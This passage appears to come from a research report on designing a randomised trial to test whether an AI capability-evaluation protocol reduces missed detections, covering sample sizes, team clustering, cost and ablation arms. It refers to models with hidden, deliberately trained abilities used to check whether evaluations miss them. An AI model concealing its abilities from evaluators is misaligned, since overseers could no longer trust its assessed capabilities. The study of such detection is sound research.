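### Comparing a protocol with ordinary practice

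All these methods measure how much an evaluation misses, but measuring how much a protocol helps requires the randomised experiment outlined earlier, in which some teams follow the protocol and others work as usual with the same resources. The teams would test models with known abilities so that their verdicts could be checked, and neither the teams nor the people scoring the verdicts would know which model was which.

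The number of verdicts needed depends on how often ordinary practice misses capable models. Each group would have to judge about 40 capable models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 43% to 15%, as large as the one in Hangzhou. Each would have to judge about 900 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%. A fairly small trial could therefore test for a gain of the clinical size, but not for a modest one.

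Verdicts from the same team also tend to be right or wrong together. If each team judges ten capable models and the correlation between its verdicts is 0.1, the number of verdicts on capable models needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 40 to 76, which requires eight teams per group. If every team also judges ten models without the ability, the trial involves 320 evaluations. AISI's full hacking evaluation cost a little over $5,000 in computing. At that rate, computing for the trial would cost about $1.7 million, and staff would probably cost more.

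Researchers should report each group's miss rate along with its false alarms and "inconclusive" verdicts. They should count the teams' final verdicts, because an AI safety committee could leave its verdict unchanged after a better test, much as clinicians in the STADIA trial did with their diagnoses.

If the protocol helps, developers will want to know which part to keep. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two scaffolds on the same model and tasks, so it measured the effect of the whole package, not of any single rule, as the paper acknowledges. It proposes further experiments that change only one component. A trial of a protocol could add a third group that follows every rule except repeated runs, or one that receives a larger budget and no rules. The second option would show how much of the gain comes from the written procedure and how much from its users' extra time and attention,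 which the coma studies left open.

Hidden abilities that researchers train into a model may not resemble natural ones, so the trial should also include older, unaltered models whose abilities were discovered only after their first evaluation. Few such cases are well documented, and developers hold most of the models and records in which more could be found.
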